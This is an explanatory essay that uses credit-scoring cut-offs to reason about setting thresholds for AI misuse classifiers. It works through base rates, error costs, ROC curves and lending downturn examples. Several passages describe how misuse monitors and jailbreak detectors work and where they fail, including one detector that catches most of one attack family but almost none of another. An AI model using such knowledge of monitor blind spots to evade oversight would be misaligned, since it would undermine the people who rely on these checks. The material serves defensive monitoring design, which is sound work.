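# Setting decision thresholds for AI misuse classifiers as base rates change: what credit-scoring cut-offs in booms and crises suggest

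## Credit cut-offs and misuse thresholds as the same kind of decision

A credit score summarises how likely a borrower is to repay, and a lender's cut-off is the lowest score at which it will approve an application. A misuse classifier is an automated system that scores a request to an AI model, the model's reply or a whole conversation for how likely it is to be harmful. The developer's threshold is the score at which it blocks the request or sends it to a weaker model. Lenders have used cut-offs through several booms and recessions, but AI developers are newer to the problem. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first deployed models with blocking classifiers against biological weapons in May 2025, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

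Lenders and AI developers face the same kind of decision. A lender does not know whether an applicant will default, and a developer does not know whether a user will do harm with an answer, but each has to act on a single score, and any threshold will misclassify some cases. Credit scoring and misuse detection have separate literatures, though, and neither field has tested this comparison, which is inferred from how each works.

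### What happens on each side of the line

Lenders have more options than accepting or declining an applicant. VantageScore, a company that produces credit scores, explains in a newsletter that a cut-off can apply to a whole product or only to a given interest rate or set of terms, so one bank may have several cut-offs for the same card. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, makes a similar distinction in its quarterly survey of loan officers. In *The October 2025 Senior Loan Officer Opinion Survey on Bank Lending Practices*, it uses "standards" for a bank's policies on approving applications and "terms" for the conditions on the loans the bank approves. It also asks banks to what extent they lend to people who miss their scoring thresholds, so banks evidently make exceptions.

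AI developers have a comparable range of responses. When Anthropic launched its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026, it arranged for queries on some sensitive topics to get an answer from the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. This is a fallback, and the nearest lending equivalent is probably a smaller loan on worse terms. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes these safeguards as conservatively tuned: they catch some harmless requests, and they trigger on average in less than 5% of sessions. (That 5% is a share of all sessions, harmful ones included, so it is not an error rate.)

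Anthropic can also move the threshold. Its account of Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers describes an adjustable "safety margin", a band of probably benign requests that it deliberately blocks to miss fewer harmful ones. It made this band wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A developer can also find out more about the user. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two current models are the same model underneath. Everyone can use Fable, which has cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations with a beneficial use in those fields can apply for Mythos.

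A high credit score means a safe applicant, while a high classifier score means a suspicious request. A lender who raises the cut-off therefore refuses more applicants, while a developer who raises the threshold refuses fewer requests. The terms "tighten" (refuse more) and "loosen" (refuse fewer) avoid this confusion, and loan officers already use them.

### Two errors and how to count them

Scoring produces errors because good and bad cases overlap. Two people with a credit score of 700 may look identical on file, even though one will later lose a job. The overlap is at least as much of a problem in cybersecurity. A penetration tester, whom a company pays to break into its own systems, may send a model the same request as a criminal. Anthropic says the difference is who is doing the work and under what authorisation, but the wording of the request may show neither.

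A hypothetical lender has 10,000 applicants, 500 of whom would default if they got a loan. A "positive" here is a case the system treats as bad.

| | Refused | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad cases (would default) | 300 true positives | 200 false negatives | 500 |
| Good cases (would repay) | 950 false positives | 8,550 true negatives | 9,500 |
| Total | 1,250 | 8,750 | 10,000 |

The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of all cases that are bad (500 of 10,000, or 5%). A false positive is a good case refused, and a false negative is a bad case let through. The true-positive rate is the share of bad cases refused (300 of 500, or 60%). The false-positive rate is the share of good cases refused (950 of 9,500, or 10%). Precision is the share of refused cases that are bad (300 of 1,250, or 24%). The same table works for a misuse classifier if "would default" becomes "harmful" and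 "refused" becomes "blocked".

Tightening the cut-off raises both the true-positive rate and the false-positive rate, and loosening it lowers both. Only a score that separates the groups better can improve one rate without worsening the other.

Unlike these two rates, precision also depends on the base rate. Suppose a recession doubles the share of future defaulters to 10%, while good and bad applicants score as they did before and the lender keeps the same cut-off. The lender still refuses 60% of the bad applicants (now 600 of 1,000) and 10% of the good ones (900 of 9,000), so precision rises from 24% to 40%. But the share of accepted applicants who default also rises, from 2.3% (200 of 8,750) to 4.7% (400 of 8,500), and the lender's losses roughly double.

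VantageScore makes the same point without the arithmetic: a score of 700 can mean a fairly low chance of default in good times and a much higher one when unemployment is high. A lender that wants to keep its default rate steady must then raise its cut-off. VantageScore sells scores and has an interest in lenders checking them often, but the arithmetic supports its point regardless.

The recession has damaged calibration, the match between scores and probabilities. In a calibrated system, 2% of the cases given a 2% risk turn out bad. The hypothetical lender's score still ranks safer applicants above riskier ones, but the probabilities assigned to those scores last year now understate the risk.

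### The same detector at three base rates

A base rate of 5% or 10% is high for misuse detection, where bad cases may be much rarer. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, October 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses each of its conversations for harm right after it responds. On Claude Fable 5, with a false-positive rate of 1%, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had marked as possibly harmful, and 94% of the most urgent ones. The assessment includes a priority score for human review, so a flag is closer to referring a conversation to a reviewer than to refusing a request.

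This example treats the 78% and the 1% as true-positive and false-positive rates and applies them to a million conversations. If 1 conversation in 100 is harmful, the method flags 7,800 of the 10,000 harmful ones along with 9,900 harmless ones, so precision is about 44%. If 1 in 1,000 is harmful, it flags 780 harmful conversations and 9,990 harmless ones, and precision drops to about 7%. If 1 in 10,000 is harmful, it flags 78 harmful conversations and 9,999 harmless ones, and fewer than 1% of the flags are right.

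Harmful conversations have become a hundred times rarer, but the number of flags has fallen only from 17,700 to 10,077, because most flagged conversations are harmless. A team that tracked only the number of flags would have a poor idea of how much misuse there was.

Even when only 1 conversation in 10,000 is harmful, a flagged conversation is about 77 times as likely to be harmful as one picked at random, which is enough to justify a second look but not a ban. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system that works this way. A first stage that uses little compute screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier for the decision. The first stage can tolerate more false positives because its flags do not lead straight to refusals. It also raises the base rate for the second stage. If 1 conversation in 1,000 is harmful and the first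 stage performs like the detector above, about 7% of what it passes on is harmful. A second check with the same two rates would then reach a precision of about 86% if the two stages' errors were independent. They probably would not be, since a harmless request that one classifier wrongly flags is likely to be flagged by the other.

Zhang and colleagues measured the 78% against a stronger classifier's flags, not against the truth. The calculation leaves out harmful conversations that both systems miss, so the real true-positive rate could well be lower. The stronger classifier must also raise some false alarms, and when harm is rare these could outnumber its correct flags. Much of the 78% would then be agreement about harmless conversations. The precision figures above illustrate the effect of the base rate and are not estimates of how good self-assessment is.

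### Axelsson's argument

Computer security researchers faced this problem long before it arose for language models. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) is an early description of it for intrusion detection systems, which search a computer's activity logs for signs of a break-in. The paper starts with a medical example. In it, a test is 99% accurate for both sick and healthy people, and 1 person in 10,000 has the disease. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the 1% of healthy people who test positive vastly outnumber the sick. The base-rate fallacy is judging such a result by the test's accuracy and forgetting how rare the disease is.

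Axelsson then imagines a small computer installation with a couple of dozen users. It produces a million log records a day and has two attempted intrusions, each of which touches about ten records, so 20 records in a million are bad. If the detector catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm on just 1 harmless record in 100,000, about two-thirds of its alarms are genuine. If it catches only 70% of intrusions, that share falls only slightly, to 58%. But if the false-positive rate rises to 1 in 1,000, the share falls to about 2%, even with perfect detection. Axelsson concludes that the false-alarm rate is what limits an intrusion detection system.

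The self-assessment figures follow the same pattern. With 1 harmful conversation in 10,000, raising the true-positive rate from 78% to 94% would lift precision only from 0.8% to 0.9%. Cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% instead would lift precision to about 7%.

Part of Axelsson's argument is that the installation's one security officer, who has other duties, will learn to ignore a system that is usually wrong. There were no experiments on intrusion detection, so Axelsson relies on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants, which suggested that most would have stopped trusting the alarms by the time half were false. The figure of two intrusions a day is also an assumption. The algebra doesn't depend on the operator studies or on this figure, but any claim about how many false alarms are too many does. A later paper, *Intrusion-Detection Policies for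 IT Security Breaches*, accepts the base-rate problem and proposes "waiting-time policies" as an alternative to acting on every alarm, which is costly, and ignoring them all, which makes the detector useless.

When a classifier blocks requests automatically, its false alarms burden users rather than tiring an officer. Anthropic reports that its two-stage system refused 0.05% of harmless queries over one month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, one-twentieth of the 1% rate above. Yet if 1 query in 10,000 were harmful and the system caught every harmful query, only about one refusal in six would be correct.

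### When the numbers move

Axelsson treated the base rate as more or less settled and thought that, if anything, it would fall, because faster computers would produce more log data and intrusions were unlikely to keep pace. Lenders cannot assume this, because defaults rise and fall with the economy. For AI misuse, the direction is harder to predict. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that AI-assisted attacks have spread from state-backed groups to criminals and hacktivists, which suggests that the number of harmful conversations is rising. But the base rate is the share of all conversations that are harmful, so it could still fall if ordinary use grows faster. Published case studies do not show which way the share is moving. For example, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and presents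 them as the most notable and novel cases, not as typical misuse.

The consequences of the two errors also change, and they can move the threshold even when the base rate stays the same. Many of the banks that tightened business lending in the third quarter of 2025 told the Federal Reserve they did so partly because of a worse or more uncertain economic outlook, which mainly concerns the base rate. Many also cited a reduced tolerance for risk, which concerns how much a bad loan costs them. Banks that eased lending mostly cited competition from other lenders. Anthropic's wider safety margin for Fable 5 looks like a response to the consequences of errors. The company said it worried that a more capable model could do more serious damage if misused, and it did not claim that more of its users had bad intentions.

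US banks are currently adjusting their credit cut-offs. They tightened standards for credit cards in roughly the second quarter of 2026 (Derby, *Fed lending officer survey finds stable standard*, 2026) and for subprime mortgages and small businesses in the third (PYMNTS, *Fed*, 2026). In another period, a significant net share of banks lowered the minimum credit score for a credit card (American Banker, *Fed sees loosening credit standards as lending demand returns*).

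Banks move their cut-offs, but this does not show that they move them well or that an AI developer should do the same. It leaves open whether a threshold should move when the base rate changes or when either kind of error becomes more or less serious, and if so, how fast and on what evidence. A formula links the best threshold to the base rate and to how serious each kind of error is. It gives a clearer answer on whether to move the threshold than on how fast to move it or what evidence to require.

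## How base rates and error costs determine the threshold

Suppose a calibrated classifier gives a request a probability p of being harmful. A developer who blocks the request makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, and this mistake costs C_FP, the cost of a false positive. A developer who answers it makes a mistake with probability p, at a cost of C_FN, the cost of a false negative. Blocking costs less on average when (1 − p) × C_FP is smaller than p × C_FN. Rearranging this gives the rule to block when

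p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The right-hand side is a probability limit that depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If they are equal, the limit is 50%. If a miss costs 10,000 times as much as a false block, the limit is 1 in 10,001, or about 0.01%, and the developer should block many requests that are almost certainly harmless. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives a general version of this rule and points out that a bank can be right to decline a large card transaction that is probably legitimate.

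The cost of an error is the difference between the outcomes of the wrong decision and the right one for the same case. Elkan criticises the cost table supplied with a well-known set of German loan data for mixing baselines. The table assigns a cost of 5 to lending to a defaulter, 1 to turning away a good customer and 0 to a correct decision. The 5 is money lost, while the 1 is profit the bank never earned. Refusing an applicant leaves the bank's cash unchanged, whoever the applicant is. Using a single baseline changes the bank's total cost but not the cut-off in this case, because the gap between refusing and lending is still 1 for a good customer and 5 for a bad one. The bank should therefore refuse anyone with more than a 1 in 6 chance of default.

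The limit can also differ from case to case. In Elkan's card example, the bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent transaction and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one. Approving a fraudulent transaction costs the bank the whole amount, and approving a legitimate one earns it 2%. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 purchase if the chance of fraud is above about 15%, and a $10,000 purchase if it is above about 2%. By the same logic, a developer would want a lower limit for requests about biological weapons than for requests about phishing emails, because missing a harmful one could do far more damage.

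### From a probability limit to a score threshold

The base rate does not appear in the probability limit. It affects the decision through p, because the same suspicious wording is stronger grounds for blocking when harmful requests are common. Bayes' rule separates the two influences:

p / (1 − p) = likelihood ratio × base rate / (1 − base rate)

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often a given score occurs among harmful requests than among harmless ones. If 5% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones get a particular score, that score has a likelihood ratio of 5. Combining this equation with the probability limit gives a second form of the rule, which is to block when

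likelihood ratio > (C_FP / C_FN) × (1 − base rate) / base rate

Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, recommend the same formula for yes-or-no diagnoses ranging from cancer screening to checking aircraft wings for cracks. They credit it to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, who worked it out in 1954 for detecting electronic signals. The formula requires both the base rate and the costs of error. Kaivanto and Steel (2019) likewise argue that scientists need information about base rates, as well as the costs of error, to decide how much evidence to demand before accepting a claim.

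The table applies the formula to a hypothetical developer in a calm period, when 1 in 100,000 requests is harmful, and in a surge, when 1 in 10,000 is.

| | Base rate | Cost of a miss, in false blocks | Likelihood ratio needed to block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | about 10 |
| Surge | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | about 1 |
| Calm, with costlier misses | 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 | about 1 |

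In the calm period, the developer should block only requests whose scores are at least ten times as typical of harmful use as of harmless use. In the surge, it should block any request whose score is even slightly more typical of harmful use than of harmless use. A tenfold rise in the cost of a miss has the same effect on the threshold as a tenfold rise in the base rate.

The higher base rate and the higher cost of misses lead to the same threshold, but the first raises the probability that a request is harmful, and the second lowers the limit above which the developer should block it. A request with a likelihood ratio of 5 has about a 0.005% probability of being harmful in the calm period and about a 0.05% probability in the surge. The limit is 0.01% in both, so the developer should answer the request in the calm period and block it in the surge. If misses become costlier in the calm period,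 the probability stays at 0.005% but the limit falls to 0.001%, so the developer should block the request then too.

Elkan proves a formula for updating the probabilities when the base rate changes. Under this formula, if the odds of harm across all requests rise tenfold, the odds for each request also rise tenfold. A developer that skips this update keeps blocking at a likelihood ratio of 10. Its limit would still be set to 0.01%, but requests just below the line would now have about a 0.1% chance of being harmful.

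The lender in the German example faces a smaller adjustment. At a base rate of 5%, it should refuse applicants whose scores have a likelihood ratio above 3.8. If a recession doubles the base rate to 10%, the threshold drops to 1.8.

The formula can also expose an implausible cost estimate. If the base rate in the example rose to 1 in 1,000, the required likelihood ratio would fall to 0.1, and the developer would have to block every request except those at least ten times more typical of harmless use than of misuse. A developer who would never do this should doubt either the figure of 10,000 or the assumption that the total cost is the sum of the costs of individual errors. Blocking most users probably costs more than the sum of their individual annoyances, because users would leave.

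Responses milder than refusal need their own thresholds. Swets and colleagues suggest setting two or three thresholds on the same scale when graded actions are available. If sending a request to a weaker model inconveniences a harmless user a tenth as much as a refusal and prevents nearly as much harm, the developer can do it at about a tenth of the likelihood ratio required for a refusal.

### Thresholds that ignore costs and base rates

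Many published thresholds are set by simpler rules. Safeguard models usually use a threshold of 0.5, according to *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025). If scores are calibrated, this threshold is right only if a miss is no worse than a false block. Another common choice is the threshold that maximises F1, a measure that combines precision with the true-positive rate. Because precision depends on the base rate, this threshold depends on the share of harmful prompts in the test set. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) tests Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a set of options, and finds the best F1 at a threshold of 0.60 on 970 prompts. It warns that this threshold need not minimise harmful answers at an acceptable refusal rate.

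*Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) uses the Youden index, which gives equal weight to the true-positive rate and the share of good cases accepted. Maximising the index means setting the threshold at a likelihood ratio of 1. This threshold happens to suit the surge in the example above, but in the calm period it would be right only if a miss were about 100,000 times as bad as a false block.

Correcting for the base rate works only if the scores behave like probabilities. *CT0* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) reports a test in which a small cybersecurity model scored 165 texts containing malicious instructions and 70 harmless ones. A randomly chosen malicious text outscored a randomly chosen harmless one 99.8% of the time, yet a threshold of 0.5, fixed in advance, caught only 21 of the malicious texts. A larger model in the same series ranked the texts slightly less well but caught 145 at the same threshold.

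Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, changed the base rates by resampling labelled data. For the models they tested, including Jev, a moderate shift mattered less than the calibration error the models already had. On a hate-speech dataset, Jev's stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by an average of 28 percentage points before any shift. Correcting for the new base rates without using labels reduced calibration error under shift by less than 2 points, while recalibrating on labelled examples reduced it far more. A developer with a poorly calibrated classifier may therefore gain more from labelling a sample of requests than from refining its estimate of the base rate.

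### When tightening pays

A developer can work from measured error rates instead of probabilities. An ROC curve plots a classifier's true-positive rate against its false-positive rate at every threshold. The slope at any threshold is the share of harmful requests that a slight tightening would newly block, divided by the share of harmless requests it would newly block. This slope equals the likelihood ratio of the score at that threshold, so the developer should keep tightening until it falls to the likelihood ratio in the formula.

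Published results often give only a few points on the curve. Provost and Fawcett (2001), in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, show how to compare two of them. Moving to the tighter threshold pays if

base rate / (1 − base rate) × C_FN / C_FP > rise in false-positive rate / rise in true-positive rate

Mayoral-Vilches reports results for the CT0 classifier on WildJailbreak, a public test set of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) and harmless prompts that resemble them. At a threshold of 0.3, CT0 caught 88.9% of the harmful requests and wrongly flagged 6.7% of the harmless ones. At the tighter threshold of 0.2, these rates rose to 95.5% and 16.2%. Tightening therefore adds 6.6 percentage points to the true-positive rate and 9.5 to the false-positive rate, so it is worthwhile only if the left-hand side of the inequality exceeds 9.5/6.6, or about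 1.44.

At the surge's base rate of 1 in 10,000, a million requests would include 100 harmful ones. Tightening the threshold would catch six or seven more of these but block about 95,000 more harmless requests, so it would be worthwhile only if a miss were at least roughly 14,400 times as bad as a false block. For the developer in the example, a miss is 10,000 times as bad, so the threshold should stay at 0.3 even in the surge. In the calm period, tightening would be worthwhile only if a miss were at least about 144,000 times as bad.

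These figures are uncertain because the test set has 2,000 harmful requests but only 210 harmless ones. The two false-positive rates correspond to 14 and 34 requests, a difference of only 20. Given sampling error alone, the true break-even value could be anywhere from roughly 0.9 to 2.2.

The kind of harmless request matters even more. All 210 harmless requests from WildJailbreak look like jailbreaks, while most real users make ordinary requests. Suppose that only 1 harmless request in 100 resembled those in WildJailbreak and that CT0 passed all the others at either threshold. Tightening would then block an extra 0.095% of harmless traffic instead of 9.5%, and the break-even cost ratio at a base rate of 1 in 10,000 would be 144 instead of 14,400. The developer in the example should then tighten in both periods.

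### When bad cases change their appearance

The calculations so far assume label shift, meaning that the base rate changes but good cases and bad cases each look the same as before. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, motivate this assumption with medicine, where diseases cause symptoms. An epidemic increases the number of patients with a disease but does not change the symptoms unless the organism mutates. If the symptoms stay the same, so do a test's true-positive and false-positive rates.

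Webb and Ting (2005), in *On the Application of ROC Analysis to Predict Classification Performance*, argue that an ROC curve is a poor guide to performance under a new base rate in two situations: when a class contains subgroups that grow at different speeds, and when the features cause the class instead of the other way round. Fawcett and Flach (2005) reply that many real problems resemble the epidemic, but they accept that subgroups are a problem. In their example of mobile phone fraud, the true-positive rate can change along with the base rate if one type of fraudster becomes more common and behaves differently from the rest.

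The assumption probably fits lending badly, because an applicant's circumstances help cause the default. When a recession closes a large employer, people with good credit records start to miss payments. Defaulters then have better scores on average than they used to, so a good score is weaker evidence that an applicant will repay than it was in last year's data. A lender that corrected only for the higher base rate of default would still approve too many applicants with good scores.

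Misuse is closer to the epidemic, since a user's intention shapes the request. But misuse has many subgroups. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested jailbreak detectors on twelve families of attack. One detector, MTK, compares a language model's internal activity on a new prompt with its activity on known benign and malicious ones. With a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless prompts, MTK on Llama-3 caught 96% of AutoDAN attacks but only 0.2% of SAA attacks, which add a crafted string of text to the request.

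If attackers used these two families equally, MTK would catch about 48% of attacks. If SAA grew to 90% of attacks, MTK would catch about 10%. The base rate would also have risen, and a developer still using the old true-positive rate would badly underestimate how many attacks got through and use the wrong slope to decide how to respond.

The right response to a surge can differ sharply between attack families. On an older model, Llama-2, MTK's detection of SAA rose from 11% to 100% as the false-positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. For that attack, at a base rate of 1 in 10,000, tightening would be worthwhile once a miss cost about 250 times as much as a false block. A surge in SAA could therefore justify tightening on Llama-2 at a cost ratio far too low to justify it for the average jailbreak in CT0's test.

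### Choosing a threshold when the base rate is unknown

Developers may not know the base rate even roughly, since most misuse goes unlabelled. They can instead set a limit on the false-positive rate and catch as many harmful requests as possible within it, which statisticians call the Neyman-Pearson approach. This doesn't require estimates of how much harm each kind of error does, and developers can set the threshold using only harmless examples. The false-positive rate also stays within the limit when the base rate changes, provided harmless requests keep looking the same.

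Choosing the threshold that flags 5% of a sample of harmless cases does not reliably keep the true false-positive rate within a 5% budget. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, set thresholds this way on 1,000 simulated datasets and found that the true rate exceeded 5% about half the time.

Their remedy is to set aside some harmless cases, rank their scores and put the threshold high enough in the ranking that the false-positive rate is unlikely to exceed the budget. The most cautious threshold is the highest score in the sample. With n harmless cases and a budget of α, the false-positive rate at this threshold exceeds the budget with probability (1 − α)^n. To be 95% sure of meeting a 5% budget, a developer needs at least 59 harmless cases. For a budget of 0.05%, about the rate Anthropic reported for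 its two-stage system, it needs nearly 6,000.

The sample used to set the threshold must also resemble real traffic. Tehabsim and colleagues first set MTK's threshold on a curated set of instructions, aiming to flag no more than 5% of harmless prompts. At that threshold, MTK flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the language model. Setting the threshold on real users' prompts lowered the rate to around 5%, but average detection across the twelve attack families on Llama-2 fell from 97% to 57%, so the earlier detection rate had depended on exceeding the 5% limit.

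Under a fixed budget, the threshold no longer responds to the base rate. Staying at the same point on the ROC curve means blocking at the same likelihood ratio. A developer who does this through a tenfold surge is acting as if a miss had become a tenth as harmful.

Capping the number of flags, which Provost and Fawcett discuss for teams that can handle only a limited number of cases, can be worse. As harmful requests multiply, they take up more of the quota, and the developer has to loosen the threshold just when, according to the formula, it should be tightened. The effect is small when nearly all flags are false alarms, but it would be large for a lender that refused the same number of applicants every month.

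The minimax rule chooses the threshold whose worst result, over all possible base rates, is least bad. As *Deep Minimax Classifiers for Imbalanced Datasets* (2025) notes, this is the best rule for the least favourable base rate. The average cost per request is

(1 − base rate) × C_FP × false-positive rate + base rate × C_FN × miss rate

The minimax threshold is the one where C_FP × false-positive rate equals C_FN × miss rate, which makes this cost the same at every base rate. If a miss costs 10,000 times as much as a false block, the false-positive rate at that threshold must be 10,000 times the miss rate. The system can then miss at most 1 harmful request in 10,000, even if it blocks every harmless one. A classifier like CT0's would probably have to block most of its traffic to miss so few.

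Minimax is more practical if the developer can rule out very high base rates. If the base rate is certain to lie between the calm and surge levels, the worst case is the surge, and minimax means using the surge threshold all the time. The developer gives up some usefulness in calm periods by blocking requests with likelihood ratios between 1 and 10, which it would have been better to answer.

Provost and Fawcett's ROC convex hull method narrows the options without requiring exact base rates or costs. They plot every available classifier and threshold by its true-positive and false-positive rates and draw the tightest outward-curving boundary around the points. Only points on this boundary can be the cheapest choice, and the slopes on either side of a point show which combinations of base rate and error costs make it the cheapest. In one of their examples, negative cases outnumber positive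 ones by five to one, a false alarm costs $10 to $20, and a miss costs $200 to $250. The same classifier is best throughout that range, so a team can choose it without knowing the exact costs.

The table applies this method to CT0's two thresholds on WildJailbreak, and to blocking nothing and blocking everything. It assumes that one miss is as bad as 10,000 false blocks and that the measured error rates are accurate.

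| Cheapest option | Required likelihood ratio | Base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Block nothing | above 13.3 | below 1 in 133,000 |
| Threshold of 0.3 | 0.69 to 13.3 | 1 in 133,000 to 1 in 6,900 |
| Threshold of 0.2 | 0.054 to 0.69 | 1 in 6,900 to 1 in 540 |
| Block everything | below 0.054 | above 1 in 540 |

Both the calm and the surge base rates fall in the second row. With only these thresholds to choose from, the developer could keep the threshold at 0.3 through a tenfold change in the base rate and lose nothing, although adjusting it would bring some gain if more finely spaced thresholds were available.

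The hull does not identify a single threshold when the plausible range of base rates crosses one of the boundaries. A developer who knows only that the base rate is between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 2,000 would still have to choose between thresholds of 0.3 and 0.2. The method also assumes that error rates hold steady, so a surge in an attack that the classifier rarely catches would move the boundaries.

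## How lenders set a cut-off and move it in a downturn

Lenders usually know their base rate better than AI developers know theirs, because they can see which of their borrowers stop paying. A lender can therefore build the odds of repayment into the score and easily calculate how far the cut-off should move when those odds change, although it may learn of the change late.

### From application to score

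A scorecard is a table that assigns points to facts about an applicant. Modellers usually divide each fact into bands, such as ranges of income, and give each band its own points. The lender adds up the applicant's points and compares the total with an acceptance threshold chosen in advance (McDonald, Smith and colleagues, *Non-Linearity of Scorecard Log-Odds*, 2017).

They derive the points from past loans, most often with logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. They first have to define a bad loan. Sinay, Jiang and Jennings (2025), in *Cubic Ridge Regression for Scaling Machine Learning Credit Risk Scores*, counted a loan as bad if the borrower fell at least 60 days behind within 18 months or the lender wrote the loan off. A good loan was at least 18 months old, and its borrower had never been more than 30 days late.

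The model's raw output is the logarithm of the odds, where the odds are the number of good borrowers for each bad one. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so a fact that doubles the odds of repayment is worth the same number of points for every applicant. The lender then converts the log-odds into a familiar three-digit score. It picks a base score, the odds that this score should stand for, and the number of points that should double the odds:

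score = base score + points to double the odds × log₂(odds / base odds)

*An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020) describes this scaling as typical, and several of the software packages it covers do it automatically. Sinay and colleagues scaled their score to match a credit bureau's, on which 650 meant about 4.7 good loans for every bad one and each additional 30 points doubled those odds.

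In the hypothetical scorecard below, a score of 600 means the odds of repayment are 30 to 1 in a normal year, and every additional 20 points doubles the odds. In the downturn, the odds halve at every score.

| Score | Odds in a normal year | Chance of default | Odds in a downturn | Chance of default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 580 | 15 to 1 | 6.3% | 7.5 to 1 | 11.8% |
| 600 | 30 to 1 | 3.2% | 15 to 1 | 6.3% |
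| 620 | 60 to 1 | 1.6% | 30 to 1 | 3.2% |
| 640 | 120 to 1 | 0.8% | 60 to 1 | 1.6% |
| 660 | 240 to 1 | 0.4% | 120 to 1 | 0.8% |
| 680 | 480 to 1 | 0.2% | 240 to 1 | 0.4% |

### The break-even loan

Suppose the lender earns $100 on each loan that a customer repays and loses $3,000 on each default. It breaks even when 30 customers repay for each one who defaults, which in a normal year is the ratio among applicants who score 600. It should lend to anyone above that score and refuse anyone below it. The same rule applies to a misuse classifier. For the lender, a false positive means refusing a customer who would have repaid, which costs $100, and a false negative means lending to one who defaults, which costs $3,000. The highest probability of default it should accept is therefore 100/3,100, or 3.2%.

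The rule applies to the marginal loan, the riskiest one the lender will make. A lender whose loans are profitable on average may be losing money on the customers just above its cut-off.

A cut-off can also remove most of the losses and still be too loose. *Credit acceptance process strategy case studies* (2014) analyses 23,637 applications for instalment loans with an overall default rate of 13%. Approving them all would have lost about 7% of the money lent. A cut-off based on the predicted probability of default excluded the 39% of applications that accounted for 94% of the losses. The remaining loans had a default rate of only 3.9% but still lost money overall. Stricter rules that approved just 26% of applications cut the default rate to about 2% and produced a tiny profit. Loans like these probably break even at a default rate not far above 2%, so a limit of 3% or 4% would be too loose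 unless the lender expected to earn more from the same customers later.

Some lenders base the cut-off on the losses they will tolerate instead of on the point where a loan breaks even. *Forecasting Probability of Default for Consumer Loan Management with Gaussian Mixture Models* (2020) describes a method in which the lender caps its total expected loss and calculates the cut-off from that cap. According to VantageScore, lenders usually aim for an acceptable default rate among new accounts. The choice of target makes little difference in a stable economy, but it affects how far the cut-off should move in a downturn.

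### When the odds halve

In the downturn, an applicant with a score of 600 has odds of only 15 to 1. For every 16 such loans, the lender earns $1,500 from the 15 good ones and loses $3,000 on the bad one. A score of 620 now corresponds to odds of 30 to 1, so the lender has to raise its cut-off by 20 points to keep the same risk on the marginal loan. If the odds fell to a quarter of their normal level, the cut-off would have to rise by 40 points.

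The score does not make this adjustment automatically. FICO, which produces the best-known US credit scores, wrote during the COVID-19 pandemic that its scores move only gradually even when the economy changes sharply. Much of the change in the odds of repayment comes from events, such as job losses, that credit reports show late or not at all.

A downturn can also make each default more expensive. If repossessed cars sell for less and the loss on a bad loan rises from $3,000 to $3,600, the lender needs odds of 36 to 1 to break even. That adds about 5 points to the cut-off, on top of the 20.

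In a downturn, a lender that wants to hold its average default rate steady has to raise its cut-off more than one that follows the break-even rule. Suppose equal numbers of people apply at each score in the table. In a normal year, with a cut-off of 600, 1.3% of approved applicants default. If the lender keeps that cut-off in the downturn, the rate rises to 2.5%. Raising the cut-off to 620 makes the marginal loan exactly as risky as it was in the normal year, but the average default rate falls only to 1.5% because the safer borrowers have become riskier too. To get back to 1.3%, the lender would have to refuse some applicants it still expects to profit from.

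All of this assumes that 20 points double the odds everywhere on the scale, which is often untrue of real scores. McDonald and colleagues, who worked for Lloyds Banking Group, built one of the bank's scorecards in two standard ways. Both versions ranked customers well, but the relationship between predicted and actual log-odds was clearly curved. The researchers attribute the curve partly to overlapping information, such as several facts that are all missing for the same customer. Removing the overlap straightened the curve but made the ranking worse.

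Sinay and colleagues wanted 30 points to double the odds, but with the common straight-line method, the actual odds were 3.2 to 1 at a score of 620, 6.6 to 1 at 650 and 9.1 to 1 at 680. The first 30 points roughly doubled the odds, while the next 30 raised them by only about 40%. If the odds then halved at every score, a lender that raised its cut-off from 650 to 680 would have odds of about 4.6 to 1 at the new cut-off, compared with 6.6 to 1 at the old one before the fall. Using a curved relationship brought the odds much closer to the intended ones, at 2.3, 4.3 and 9.9 to 1.

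### FICO's car-loan example

In the Great Recession of 2007–09, the odds seem to have fallen by much more than half. FICO's *Addressing Portfolio Risk in Economic Uncertainty* (2022) gives the example of a car-loan lender that accepts only applicants with an expected default rate below 3% over 24 months. In the calm period from October 2013 to October 2015, the lender would have needed a cut-off score of 640 to stay within this limit. From October 2007 to October 2009, it would have needed a cut-off of 720.

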